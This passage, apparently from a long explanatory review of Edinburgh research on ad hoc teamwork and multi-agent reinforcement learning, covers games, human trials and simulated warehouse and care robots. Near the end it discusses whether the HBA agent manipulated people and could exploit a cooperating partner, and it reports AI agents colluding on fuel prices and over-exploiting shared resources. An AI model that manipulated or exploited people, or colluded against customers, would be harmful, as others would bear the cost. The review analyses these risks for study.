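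The assumption that other agents will help is sound only if no interests conflict, that is, if all agents have the same favourite outcome. In the stag hunt, each hunter can expect help because helping is also best for the other, and acting on that expectation leads to the best outcome for both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent's favourite outcome is to defect while the other cooperates. If both assume a helpful partner, both defect, which is the worst joint outcome.

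The penalty game shows a further limit of assuming a helpful partner. The game has two best outcomes, Top with Right and Bottom with Left, so the assumption gives an agent no reason to prefer Top to Bottom. If the two agents aim for different outcomes, they receive the penalty. Something else has to break the tie, such as chance events early in their joint training.

Ruoning Zhang and colleagues, with Albrecht as last author, apply optimism only to exploration. They attribute inferior outcomes partly to agents rarely trying the best joint action, according to the abstract of their 2026 paper in the group's *Publications*. In the stag hunt, suppose both agents usually hunt hare but choose at random 10% of the time. Both then hunt stag in 0.25% of rounds (0.05 × 0.05). If their exploratory choices were always stag, the action with the highest possible payoff, this would rise to 1%. The researchers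 use separate networks to estimate the highest return each action can achieve, and report better final returns and faster learning than with other improved algorithms.

### From trained teammates to strangers

All these studies tested agents only with the teammates they trained with, rather than using cross-play to test them with others. The penalty game shows how misleading this can be. Suppose k is −100 and an improved algorithm trains two teams. One learns Top with Right and the other Bottom with Left, so each team earns the maximum of 250 over 25 rounds. If the Top player from the first team is paired with the Left player from the second, they lose 100 in every round, or 2,500 in total. Observations never change in the benchmark's version of the game, so the agents get no sign that anything is wrong.

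Two teams that both settled for the safe Centre and Middle would still earn 50 after swapping players. A better algorithm for training teams can therefore make agents worse partners for strangers, because it lets them rely on risky conventions that only their teammates know.

The remedies for the other two failures also depend on joint training. SEAC needs access to every agent's experience. SePS and HyperMARL assign networks to a fixed list of agents, which would not include a newcomer from another manufacturer. Pareto Actor-Critic's optimism is justified when the partner learns the same way. A hunter that always hunts stag earns nothing with a stranger who always hunts hare, even though their interests do not conflict.

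When Rahman and colleagues tested GPL, agents trained by MADDPG did much worse with new teammates than with the ones they had trained with. Leonard Hinckeldey and colleagues, including Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, found a similar gap in *Assistax*, their benchmark for simulated care robots. They trained a varied population of simulated people and kept some back for testing. Existing algorithms coordinated less well with simulated people whose combinations of preferences were new.

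## Tests with people and in applied simulations

Care robots and warehouse robots have to work with people, but most of the Edinburgh experiments paired the learner with programs. In 2012 Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA, their algorithm for planning against a list of types, with hundreds of people in two simple games. Later projects studied more realistic warehouse and care tasks, but with simulated people.

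### Games at a science exhibition

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had a stand at the Royal Society's Summer Science Exhibition and picked visitors at random. The 427 participants were aged 9 to 72, with an average age of about 17. Given a choice of two games, 186 chose the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and 241 chose Rock-Paper-Scissors. Both games used the payoffs given earlier.

Each visitor played two matches of 20 rounds on a laptop, one against HBA and one against a rival algorithm that had to learn everything about its opponent during the match. The rival was CJAL in the Prisoner's Dilemma and JAL in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The order was random, and visitors did not know which algorithm they were playing. After each round, the screen showed both players' actions and scores.

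Albrecht and Ramamoorthy expected people to switch between several simple habits instead of following one complicated strategy. They wrote five types for the first game and six for the second, and gave every type the same prior.

| Game | Type | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round |
| | Tit for tat | Cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last action |
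| | Tit for two tats | Cooperates twice, then only if the opponent cooperated in both of the last two rounds |
| | Optimistic | Cooperates at first, and often forgives an opponent that has usually returned its cooperation |
| | Pessimistic | Defects twice, and after every defection by the opponent |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | Copycat | Copies the opponent's last action |
| | Retry if won | Repeats its last action unless it lost |
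| | Self-focused (two versions) | Tends to avoid the actions it took in the last one or two rounds |
| | Opponent-focused (two versions) | Assumes that the opponent is self-focused and plays the best reply |

For example, suppose a self-focused player with a two-round memory has just played rock and then paper. It now plays scissors with probability 2/3 and rock with probability 1/3. An opponent-focused player who expects this will play rock, which wins two times out of three and otherwise draws.

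#### Results

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, HBA planned up to ten rounds ahead, which is enough to make cooperation worthwhile against many of the opponent types it considered. Suppose ten rounds remain and HBA predicts that its opponent will play tit for tat, starting with cooperation. Defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. HBA's planning accounted for when the match would end, so it always had an incentive to defect in the final round, when the opponent could no longer respond.

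In more than 28% of matches with HBA, the algorithm and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. This did not happen in any match with CJAL. The two players' combined payoff was also significantly higher with HBA. The same visitors played both algorithms, so HBA's better results can't be due to more cooperative visitors.

HBA's own average payoff did not differ significantly from CJAL's, so most of the extra welfare seems to have gone to the visitors. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy think HBA did better because it planned more accurately. CJAL also looked ten rounds ahead, but it had to estimate people's responses from the few rounds it had seen. HBA's types predicted responses even to sequences of moves that had not yet happened.

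In Rock-Paper-Scissors, HBA had a significantly higher winning rate than JAL (53.71% versus 43.98%), but their average payoffs were again not significantly different. The paper does not make clear whether the winning rate counts rounds or whole matches. If it counts matches, HBA could have won more often but by smaller margins.

All the comparisons used paired t-tests at the 5% level, based on the difference between each visitor's two matches. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy describe the payoffs as statistically equivalent, but finding no significant difference does not prove that two averages are equal.

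### Following people who change strategy

HBA looked only one round ahead in Rock-Paper-Scissors, so long-term planning can't explain its higher winning rate. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute the result to the weighted version of the sum posterior, which favours recent actions. In this experiment, an action from k rounds ago had the weight

f(k) = max(0, 10 − 0.05(k − 1)³)

The last six actions therefore have weights of 10, 9.95, 9.6, 8.65, 6.8 and 3.75, and older actions have no effect.

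Suppose a visitor follows type A for ten rounds and then switches to type B, and each type gives probability 1 to its own actions and 0 to the other's. After three rounds of B, an unweighted sum gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 3, so HBA's belief in B is 0.23. With the weights, B scores 10 + 9.95 + 9.6 = 29.55 and A scores 8.65 + 6.8 + 3.75 = 19.2, so the belief in B is 0.61. It reaches 1 after six rounds of B. The product posterior would be undefined after the switch, because each type gives probability 0 to some of the observed actions.

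The weights are a disadvantage when a person does not change how they play. HBA ignores everything older than six rounds, so a few unusual moves can mislead it no matter how many rounds have been played.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy estimated how often visitors changed strategy by counting how often the most probable type changed. The average was 4.45 types per match in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each lasting about five rounds, and 8.25 types in Rock-Paper-Scissors, each lasting about two and a half. These figures fit the idea that people switch between simple habits, but they come from HBA's beliefs. Someone who played at random, or followed one strategy that was not on the list, would also appear to keep switching. The experiment did not include a version of HBA without the weights, so it cannot show how much the weights contributed to the higher winning rate.

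### Did HBA manipulate people?

In the paper's introduction, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy write that HBA "was able to manipulate the beliefs of humans" so that both players ended up cooperating, which maximised HBA's efficiency. They are more cautious when discussing the results, writing that HBA can plan the effects of its actions on the other player and so may choose actions that manipulate that player's decisions.

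The more cautious statement describes how the algorithm works. Most of HBA's types for the Prisoner's Dilemma respond to HBA's actions, so its plan accounts for how cooperating now affects the visitor's later choices. The stronger statement goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers recorded visitors' actions but did not ask what they believed. Visitors could also have influenced HBA, since a visitor who deliberately rewarded cooperation and punished defection would have led it to cooperate. Asking visitors to predict HBA's next action in each round would have been a more direct test. The claim about efficiency is also hard to reconcile with the results, because HBA earned no more than CJAL on average.

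HBA was not designed to cooperate for its own sake. If it confidently predicted that a visitor would always cooperate, its best plan would be to defect every time, leaving the visitor with nothing. This kind of planning could therefore help or exploit a person, depending on how HBA predicts they will react, which raises a safety question as well as a technical one.

The exhibition shows that a small set of hand-written types can be useful with strangers after only a few rounds, even though the visitors had no training with HBA and were not told to behave like its types. But each game had only two or three actions, both players saw everything that happened, and nobody had to move or carry anything. Twenty rounds are also too few to show whether people would learn to exploit HBA, or would still cooperate with it on another day.

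### Robots and pickers in a simulated warehouse

The group's work with the logistics company Dematic is closer to commercial use. It was supported by a fellowship from the Royal Academy of Engineering, which described the aim in *Human–robot cooperation, better batteries and bigger wind turbines targeted in research awards* as coordinating robots and people in "future commercial warehouses". The main study, *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (2022, final version 2024), deals with the order-picking problem, in which dozens of mobile robots and human pickers must coordinate their movements to collect and deliver the items customers have ordered.

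Warehouses usually coordinate this work with heuristics, fixed rules that perform reasonably well. Robots may follow a picker from shelf to shelf, or each picker may stay in one zone while the robots come and go. Both rules can waste time. If three robots reach the same zone together and each stop takes 20 seconds, the last robot waits for 40 seconds, perhaps while a picker in the next zone has nothing to do. Engineers also have to adjust the rules for each warehouse because layouts and numbers of workers vary so much. The researchers favour reinforcement learning because agents can learn from experience how to coordinate in each warehouse.

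Learning is difficult because there are so many possible decisions. If each of 20 workers can go to any of 400 shelves, there are 400²⁰ possible joint choices. The researchers therefore used a hierarchy in which a manager agent assigns a goal to each worker (a robot or a picker), and the worker learns how to pursue it. If the shelves are divided into 20 zones of 20, for example, the manager chooses one of 20 zones for each worker, and the worker chooses one of the 20 shelves in that zone. The manager and workers train together to maximise a shared objective, such as the pick rate (the number of items collected in a given time).

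*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* reports that the hierarchical methods needed less experience than ordinary multi-agent learning and achieved higher pick rates than established industry heuristics in a range of simulated warehouses. These heuristics are a harder test than other learning algorithms would be, because a company would only replace them with something better.

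However, the human pickers were simulated and trained with the robots towards the same objective, so the study tests joint training rather than ad hoc teamwork. Simulated pickers go wherever their trained policy sends them, while real pickers may take a break, stop to help a colleague or ignore an instruction that seems pointless. The manager might still beat the heuristics with real pickers, but its performance could also drop more than a simple rule's would, because it has learned to rely on what its workers will do.

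The study does not report a trial in a working warehouse, and there seems to be no public account of Dematic using the system. Testing only in simulation is common in this field. MIT's *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes a system that combines learning with expert-designed planning methods. It was also tested in simulated warehouses, which the researchers built themselves because industrial simulators were too slow. The system delivered 25% more packages per robot than traditional algorithms, and the researchers tested it on layouts that it had not seen in training.

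### A robot and a simulated patient

*Assistax* tests a robot with partners it has not trained with. Most of the researchers were at Edinburgh, and others were at Honda's research institute in Germany. Albrecht was at DeepFlow when the first version appeared in 2025. In that version, a robot arm with seven joints scratches a person's itch, washes the person's arm in bed or helps to lift the person's arm back onto the bed. The 2026 version adds feeding and tooth brushing. The simulated person can move an arm, or the head in the two new tasks, and may have tremors, weak joints or a limited range of movement.

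The researchers created partners by training many pairs of robots and simulated people together. They then discarded the robots and froze the simulated people's policies. A new robot trained with some of these simulated people and encountered others only in testing.

The 2025 version had 434 simulated people with various disabilities across its three tasks. The robot trained with a random half of them and did about equally well with the other half, but the tasks did not require much adaptation. In the arm-lifting task, for example, the person contributed little, so the result depended mainly on the robot. Conventions mattered more in the bed bath task, where two pairs that had learned different ways of washing scored 122.6 and 118.5, but less than 60 after swapping partners.

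#### New preferences

The 2026 version gives each simulated person preferences about how hard the robot presses, how fast it moves and how often it breaks and renews contact. The robot earns the full preference reward for force or speed while it stays within the preferred range. Outside the range, the reward is

exp(−(x − c)² / 2w²)

where x is the actual force or speed, c is the middle of the range and w is half its width. With the default force range of 1.5 to 3.5 newtons, c is 2.5 and w is 1. A force of 3 newtons earns the full reward of 1, while 4 newtons earns about 0.32 and 5 newtons about 0.04.

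Each task now had 630 simulated people. In the main test, the robot trained with only the five who cared most about speed, and then met the other 625. The learning curves show that it did clearly worse with these unfamiliar people. The researchers call this difference a coordination gap and found that it came almost entirely from the preference rewards. The robot could still do the basic job, but not the way the new person wanted.

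The researchers made this test hard on purpose. The gap shrank considerably when the robot trained with more people or when the researchers chose the training group at random. The test therefore shows what happens after training with a small and unusual group, not how well robots generalise in ordinary conditions.

The robot's observations also included the person's preferred ranges and how much each preference mattered, so it did not have to discover them. It failed to act properly even on these known preferences, so having to work them out from a person's reactions would probably be harder. Methods that model a partner, such as LIAM, might help with that, but they would not by themselves solve the problem of acting on preferences once they are known.

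The researchers varied the training partners' preferences and disabilities but did not otherwise choose partners for diversity. They suggest BRDiv, which generates partners that need different responses, as a possible next step.

#### Faster simulation

*Assistax* runs on graphics processors, which can simulate more than a thousand copies of a task at once. According to the abstract in the group's *Publications*, it simulates up to 412 times as fast as comparable environments on ordinary processors. This figure excludes learning and compares 1,024 parallel copies with a single copy of an older simulator, Assistive Gym. For a complete training run of 40 million steps, the time fell from about 8.3 hours to about 20 minutes, a speedup of roughly 25 times. The researchers consider even this comparison only a rough guide because the two programs differ in other ways.

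A 25-fold gain still lets researchers repeat each experiment and tune every algorithm properly. The researchers tried at least 168 combinations of settings for each algorithm and task, and ran the final versions 16 times.

The software runs faster because its simulation is less realistic. It represents bodies and furniture with simple rigid shapes, and leaves out cloth, liquids and some collisions. The robot receives the exact position of the person's arm or mouth, which a real robot would have to estimate from cameras. These simplifications matter more for predicting whether a robot could safely brush someone's teeth than for comparing algorithms.

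### What a convincing trial would need

None of these tests combines real people with a realistic task.

| | Science exhibition | Warehouse study | Care benchmark, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 427 visitors | Simulated pickers | 630 simulated people per task |
| What the agent had to go on | A short list of guessed behaviours | Joint training with the same pickers | Training with five people, and each new person's stated preferences |
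| Could partners change during the test? | Yes | Not beyond their trained policies | Not beyond their trained policies |
| Task | Two small games | Collecting and delivering orders | Five kinds of physical care |

Simulations give researchers much better control, since they can test two algorithms with exactly the same partners, repeat every episode and let robots make mistakes that would injure a person. Researchers can also create as many simulated partners as they like, but the resulting sample sizes are misleading. The care benchmark's 625 test partners all came from a few learning algorithms and the same formula for preferences, whereas the exhibition had fewer partners who differed in ways that nobody had programmed. If real patients differ in some way that the formula leaves out, such as changing their minds halfway through a wash, testing with another thousand simulated partners will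 not reveal the problem.

A convincing trial would use people who played no part in training or tuning the robot and who resemble its future users. We can learn little about patients in a care home from exhibition visitors with an average age of about 17. The robot would have to work out people's preferences from what they do and say, and cope when those preferences change.

The trial would also need to separate the benefit of adapting from that of having a good robot. Each person could work with two versions of the robot, one that adapts to them and one that does not, in random order and without being told which is which. A human helper would be a useful third comparison, as the human players were in the foraging experiment.

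The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose one robot completes a task with 70% of people and another with 80%, and each person works with only one of them. A trial would need about 290 people per robot to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both robots with each person usually requires fewer people. The researchers should count every refusal and emergency stop as a failure, and ask participants whether they felt safe and in control. They would also need several sessions, because trust and habits take time to form. In a related 2026 article listed in the group's *Publications*, Sharmita Dey and colleagues, including Albrecht, propose, but do not test, robots that have a memory that takes account of trust and that adapt to the norms of the people around them.

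Trials of this size are expensive, so researchers look for substitutes. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides artificial partners for the card game Hanabi, trained on a large collection of human games. These partners should behave more like people than agents trained only on reward do, and every research group can test against the same ones. The organisers released 3,079 of the human games for training, but kept the partners on their own server so that developers could not train with them directly.

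Simulated partners built from past games are most useful for choosing which algorithms to test with people. They can imitate how people played with their teammates in those games, but may poorly predict what people would do with a robot that behaves in a way they have never seen.

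## The surveys and the textbook

Each experiment described so far tested a few methods with a few kinds of partner. Surveys are broader, and members of the Edinburgh group wrote or co-wrote three between 2017 and 2022. A survey can show what researchers have tried and which assumptions they share. But it is evidence about published research, so its findings depend on which papers its writers looked for and how they sorted them.

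### Models of other agents

In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) tried to connect research communities that had separately developed agent models for uses as different as poker and dialogue systems. The survey appeared in a journal in 2018. Albrecht listed Edinburgh as his affiliation, but the two did the work in Stone's group at Texas.

The survey includes a paper if a significant part of the paper deals with modelling other agents, a rule that other researchers might have applied differently. It leaves out activity recognition, the task of working out from raw sensor data which action another agent took. A rescue robot with a camera, for example, would have to solve that problem before it could use most of the methods covered. The survey sorts the methods into seven main classes.

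| Class | What the model predicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Action probabilities, learned from observed actions | May need many observations |
| Type-based reasoning | Action probabilities, from a list of possible behaviours | Fails if the list is wrong, and the beliefs do not reveal this |
| Classification | A label such as "aggressive", or a number | Often needs a lot of data and is hard to update during a game |
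| Plan recognition | The agent's goal and, to some extent, its next steps | Often needs a hand-written library of plans |
| Recursive reasoning | The next action, by simulating what the agent thinks others think | Expensive, and assumes a rational agent |
| Graphical models | Action probabilities, from a diagram of the agent's beliefs and preferences | Copes badly with long sequences of decisions |
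| Group modelling | The joint action, goal or plan of a group | Complex, because members depend on one another |

HBA uses type-based reasoning, but its conceptual types learn from similar past states, which is a form of policy reconstruction. A single learner can therefore combine several classes of modelling method.

Albrecht and Stone also recorded each paper's assumptions on eight points. Five concern the modelled agents: whether they act randomly, change their behaviour, act independently and share goals, and whether the modeller knows what their decisions depend on. The other three concern the order of moves, how the model represents states and actions, and how much the modeller can observe. Where a paper was vague, they inferred its assumptions.

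The resulting tables show which assumptions are common across papers. Of the 14 papers on group modelling, 13 assume that behaviour does not change, and all 14 assume that the modeller knows what the group's decisions depend on. A newcomer to a rescue team may not know what the team's decisions depend on, and the team's behaviour may change.

The survey also covers ways to limit how much a wrong model reduces a learner's return, though these do not necessarily protect the people around the learner. Suppose a learner's model predicts that its opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors will always play rock. Always playing paper gains 1 per round if the model is right, but loses 1 per round if the opponent plays scissors instead. If the learner plays paper with probability 1 − δ and otherwise chooses at random, its average gain or loss shrinks to 1 − δ. A higher δ reduces both the possible loss and the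 possible gain.

Albrecht and Stone ended their survey with nine open problems. Researchers at Edinburgh and elsewhere have since worked on several of them. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023), for example, deals with ad hoc teamwork under partial observability.

| Open problem | Later work |
|---|---|
| Combining modelling methods | GPL combines learned type vectors with a network that predicts actions |
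| Learning behaviour from partial observations | LIAM, the 2023 extension of GPL and *Making Friends in the Dark* |
| Exploring another agent's behaviour safely and cheaply | MeLIBA learns to take actions that reveal a partner's type, but this does not make them safe |
| Discovering what an agent's decisions depend on | Embeddings can capture this, but do not show it in a readable form |
| Fast implementations | An encoder avoids running every type at each step, but needs long training |
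| Changing behaviour | Some methods detect switches between known types; partners that learn are harder |
| Actions that take time | Not among the variations that the 2022 survey of ad hoc teamwork discusses |
| Open teams | GPL and its 2023 extension |
| Noticing and repairing a wrong model | The 2015 statistical test can reject a model, but cannot explain or repair the error |

### Agents that learn at the same time

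In *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Papoudakis, Christianos and two colleagues, all at Edinburgh, looked more closely at changing behaviour. They concentrated on recent methods that use neural networks, whereas *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), by Pablo Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, also covered bandit problems and game theory and used different categories.

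"Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes five approaches to non-stationarity. The first uses a centralised critic. The second needs no central training, and either trains an agent against copies of itself or corrects for outdated experience. The third models the other agents. The fourth, meta-learning, finds a starting network that can adapt after a few updates. In the fifth, agents communicate what they observe and intend.

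Their summary table covers 18 papers. Eight of the methods can handle only two agents. Every method that models other agents needs those agents' observations, actions or network parameters, which an unfamiliar agent is unlikely to provide. Nobody had tested any of the surveyed techniques with a changing number of agents.

Papoudakis and colleagues listed the need for private information and changing team sizes as open problems, then worked on both themselves, with LIAM in 2020 and GPL in 2021. The survey was therefore partly a plan for the group's own research, so later work on its open problems is weak evidence that the wider field shared its priorities. The other open problems were reusing knowledge between tasks, working out which agent earned a reward, and understanding when learning converges.

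### Ad hoc teamwork and related problems

In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues set out to provide the first comprehensive survey of the subject. Four of the eight authors were at Edinburgh. They found 464 papers on Google Scholar that contained the phrase "ad hoc teamwork", but their bibliography has 71 entries, some on other subjects, and they do not explain how they chose what to cite. The survey is therefore a better guide to the main ideas than to how common each one is.

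Their definition keeps the 2010 challenge's conditions of no prior coordination and no control over teammates, and requires everyone to share a common objective. Teammates may also have personal goals, as long as these do not conflict with the common one. The learner must represent what it knows, model its teammates, choose actions and adapt to new information.

The assumption of a common objective fits some of the group's own work poorly. For example, the survey's table of ad hoc teamwork experiments includes the 2012 comparison of learning algorithms, which used the Prisoner's Dilemma.

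Mirsky and colleagues also separate ad hoc teamwork from five related problems.

| Related problem | Difference from ad hoc teamwork |
|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | The designer trains several agents together |
| Agent modelling | The model may serve other purposes, including competition |
| Ad hoc teaming | A manager can assign tasks and incentives to self-interested agents |
| Human-agent interaction | The other decision-makers are people, though the two problems overlap |
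| Zero-shot coordination | All agents receive identical rewards, and the learner does not adapt during the game |

Researchers in zero-shot coordination often look for a training algorithm that produces compatible agents even when developers run it separately. Suppose two robots earn 1 for meeting at either of two identical doors, or 0.9 for meeting at the only window. If each picks a door at random, they meet half the time and earn 0.5 on average, so a good algorithm would send both to the window. An ad hoc teamwork learner could instead watch where its partner is heading and follow it to a door.

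In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022), Ted Fujimoto and colleagues treat "ad hoc teamwork" and "zero-shot coordination" as mostly synonymous and count GPL as a success of zero-shot coordination. GPL does not fit Mirsky and colleagues' definition of zero-shot coordination, because it adapts to its teammates during the game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) uses "zero-shot coordination" for any work with new partners, including people, as long as everyone's interests coincide. Searching for only one of the terms would therefore miss relevant work.

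Mirsky and colleagues called for more varied training partners, realistic tasks, fair comparisons between methods, and learners that handle open teams and partial observability together. BRDiv, *Assistax*, *JaxAHT* and the 2023 extension of GPL each at least partly address one of these needs. The survey also called for work on teammates that learn during the task, and named HBA as a notable exception among methods not designed for such teammates. Later Edinburgh work has mostly used partners with fixed policies and has given this problem less attention.

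### From games to neural networks

By the early 2020s, newcomers to multi-agent reinforcement learning had many surveys to choose from but no comprehensive textbook. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer wrote one, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), based partly on a tutorial that Albrecht and Stone gave in 2017. They released a free draft at a London conference in 2023. MIT Press published the printed edition in December 2024, and the complete PDF is still free.

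The first half of the book starts with a single learning agent, then introduces games with a single payoff table, repeated games, stochastic games and games with partial observability. It also covers solution concepts, which define what counts as a good outcome, and the older learning algorithms. The second half introduces neural networks and the main methods from the Edinburgh benchmark, including centralised critics, value decomposition and parameter sharing. The book uses level-based foraging as an example throughout. In one exercise with two agents, independent learners improve faster than a central one because each explores six actions per state, while the central learner must explore 36 combinations.

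Agent modelling takes up about 20 of the textbook's roughly 335 pages. One section covers methods ranging from counting an opponent's past actions to maintaining Bayesian beliefs about possible models, and a later one covers neural networks that predict actions or learn embeddings. Plan recognition and recursive reasoning, two of the main classes in the 2018 survey, have no sections of their own.

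The accompanying Python code implements several of the algorithms and is written mainly to be easy to read. One chapter explains extracts from it. Teachers can also download exercises and editable slides for the first nine chapters.

### What counts as solving a game

Albrecht and colleagues define a learning problem as a game model plus a solution concept. The game model specifies what agents can do and observe and what rewards they receive. The solution concept specifies which joint policies count as success. They use the game of Chicken to show why a claim to have "solved" a game must specify both.

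Two drivers are on a collision course, and each can stay on course or leave it. If both stay, each gets 0. If both leave, each gets 6. If only one stays, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. The table shows the four possible results of a single round.

| Result | Average returns | Nash equilibrium? | Correlated equilibrium? | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stays and the other leaves | 7 and 2 | Yes | Yes | 9 |
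| Each stays with probability 1/3 | 4.67 each | Yes | Yes | 9.33 |
| A signal tells one or both to leave | 5 each | No | Yes | 10 |
| Both leave | 6 each | No | No | 12 |

In a correlated equilibrium, a signal privately recommends an action to each driver, and neither can gain by ignoring it. Here the signal picks one of the three combinations without a crash, each with probability 1/3. A driver told to leave knows the other is equally likely to stay or leave, so leaving is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 on average, and staying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. A driver told to stay knows the other will leave, so staying earns 7 and leaving would earn 6.

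In Chicken, an algorithm that teaches both drivers to leave succeeds if the goal is the highest total return, but fails if the goal is a Nash equilibrium. An algorithm that ends with one driver staying and the other leaving reaches a Nash equilibrium, but not the highest total return. Two papers could therefore both report success even though neither algorithm meets the other paper's standard.

Changing the game model can also change the answer. Suppose the drivers play forever with a discount factor of 0.9, and each leaves until the other stays, then stays in every later round. If both always leave, each gets a return of 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60. A driver who deviates by staying earns 7 in that round but at most 2 in each later round, for a total of at most 7 + 0.9 × 20 = 25. Mutual leaving can therefore be a Nash equilibrium in the repeated game, even though each round has the same payoffs as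 the one-shot game.

The framework also helps interpret the Edinburgh benchmark's results in the penalty game, where all nine algorithms settled on a safe pair of actions when penalties were severe. That pair is a Nash equilibrium, so every algorithm succeeded by that standard, but none reached the best joint return.

Albrecht and colleagues distinguish convergence of the agents' policies from convergence of their average behaviour or average returns. For example, an agent that repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order plays each action a third of the time, so its average behaviour matches the equilibrium, but an opponent that spots the pattern can win every round. Albrecht and colleagues also warn that a learning curve that levels off does not prove that agents have reached a solution. Convergence guarantees were an open problem in the 2019 survey, and when they wrote the book, known guarantees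 still covered only restricted kinds of games.

Claims are easier to compare when papers state the game and the solution concept, but the experiments can still be unfair. The benchmark showed that parameter sharing or extra training can change which algorithm ranks first.

### Reception and omissions

The website for *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that the first printing sold out and that a Chinese translation is available. Albrecht also taught a summer course based on the book at a research institute in Barcelona. This is evidence of demand, but the website gives no print run and lists no course taught by anyone else. The endorsements on the site are not independent reviews, because MIT Press solicited them, and one is from Stone, Albrecht's long-time collaborator. None of this establishes how widely universities use the book.

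The textbook mostly leaves out unfamiliar partners. Albrecht and colleagues define multi-agent reinforcement learning as learning policies for several agents, in contrast to training one agent among others that the designer does not control. Nearly all the algorithms they present assume that every agent learns in the same way. The section on agents with different learning algorithms is about a page long, and no chapter or section title mentions ad hoc teamwork or zero-shot coordination. They also leave out open teams, apart from a reference to GPL and similar work.

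The definition of a learning problem has the same drawback that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy saw in equilibria, because it concerns every agent's policy, not just the newcomer's. To make a claim about working with strangers, researchers must also specify which partners the newcomer may meet and what it knows about them beforehand, as Stone and colleagues did in their 2010 test.

The book has no chapter or section on agents built on language models, partly because the authors finished the preface in February 2024 and chose to focus on lasting ideas instead of the newest algorithms. They also left out research on how agents learn to communicate, although their game models allow agents to send messages. This omission matters more for language-model agents, which can coordinate through ordinary conversation.

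The textbook has no chapter or section on safety either. The closest material includes a driving example in which collisions bring large negative rewards, and the minimax solution, which protects an agent's return against the worst possible opponent. Neither addresses harm that the designer left out of the reward, such as the danger to people when a team of warehouse robots delivers more shelves by driving too close to them.

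## Evidence and argument on cooperative AI and multi-agent safety

The Edinburgh experiments mostly measured how much reward agents collected. When agents work for different owners, it also matters who else gains or loses. Two research agendas from outside Edinburgh address this.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, define cooperative AI as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to become jointly better off. They separate it from alignment, the problem of making a machine pursue what its user intends. Cooperative AI takes everyone's preferences as given and deals with the relations between several parties. For example, two delivery robots could each obey their owners perfectly and still block each other at a loading bay. The paper lists four things that would help: understanding other agents, which includes agent modelling; communicating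 with them; making credible commitments; and building institutions such as norms and contracts.

Multi-agent safety studies how the same interactions can go wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers risks that arise, get much harder to manage or change in kind when several advanced AI agents interact. It divides the failures into three types.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What happens | Example |
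|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | The agents fail to cooperate | Two cars move to opposite sides for an ambulance and block it |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping | The agents miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Fishing fleets empty a shared lake |
| Collusion | Often competing | The agents cooperate when they should not | Pricing programs keep petrol expensive |

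Both agendas cite Albrecht and Stone's survey of agent modelling. Dafoe and colleagues use it as a guide to learning preferences from behaviour, and Hammond and colleagues recommend it for the open problems in predicting other agents. The 2025 report also cites the Edinburgh survey of non-stationarity and a 2022 paper by Elliot Fosong and colleagues on coordinating after little shared experience. Safety researchers therefore know the group's overviews, but none of these citations supports a safety argument based on HBA, LIAM or GPL.

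### How the research fits each failure

Ad hoc teamwork is most directly relevant to miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues ran a driving experiment much like the example of corridor robots that pass on different sides. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Two copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The two specialised models failed in 31 of 40, because each had learned a workable convention that conflicted with the other's.

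The same researchers expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems improve, because agents with identical goals have no reason to lie, so one can announce what it will do and the others can follow. If so, methods that infer a partner's plans from its movements will matter mainly where talking is too costly, threatens privacy or is too slow, as when a car has to respond to an approaching ambulance. Conflict and collusion may instead get worse as agents become more capable. The best-studied part of the Edinburgh programme therefore addresses miscoordination, the failure that is most likely to decrease as AI improves.

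Research on ad hoc teamwork applies less well to conflict, because most of it since the introduction of the stochastic Bayesian game assumes a common objective and well-meaning partners. Hammond and colleagues make the same criticism of research on unfamiliar partners in general, and think that settings with mixed motives may need new techniques. They describe a test called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

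Better predictions would not necessarily have helped. If a learner cares only about its own catch and correctly predicts that the other fleets will empty the lake next month, its best response is to fish harder now. Agents in such dilemmas often do react to over-exploitation by taking more, which speeds up the collapse.

Skill at cooperating adds to the danger of collusion, because an agent that can settle into a convention with a stranger without communicating has the skill that tacit collusion requires. After German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing programs in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Economists who studied the change concluded that the programs had probably learned to collude. The Prisoner's Dilemma can describe such a market if "cooperate" means keeping prices high and "defect" means undercutting the rival. Two sellers that cooperate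 then profit at their customers' expense. In this market, the mutual cooperation that HBA reached with visitors at the science exhibition would count as a failure.

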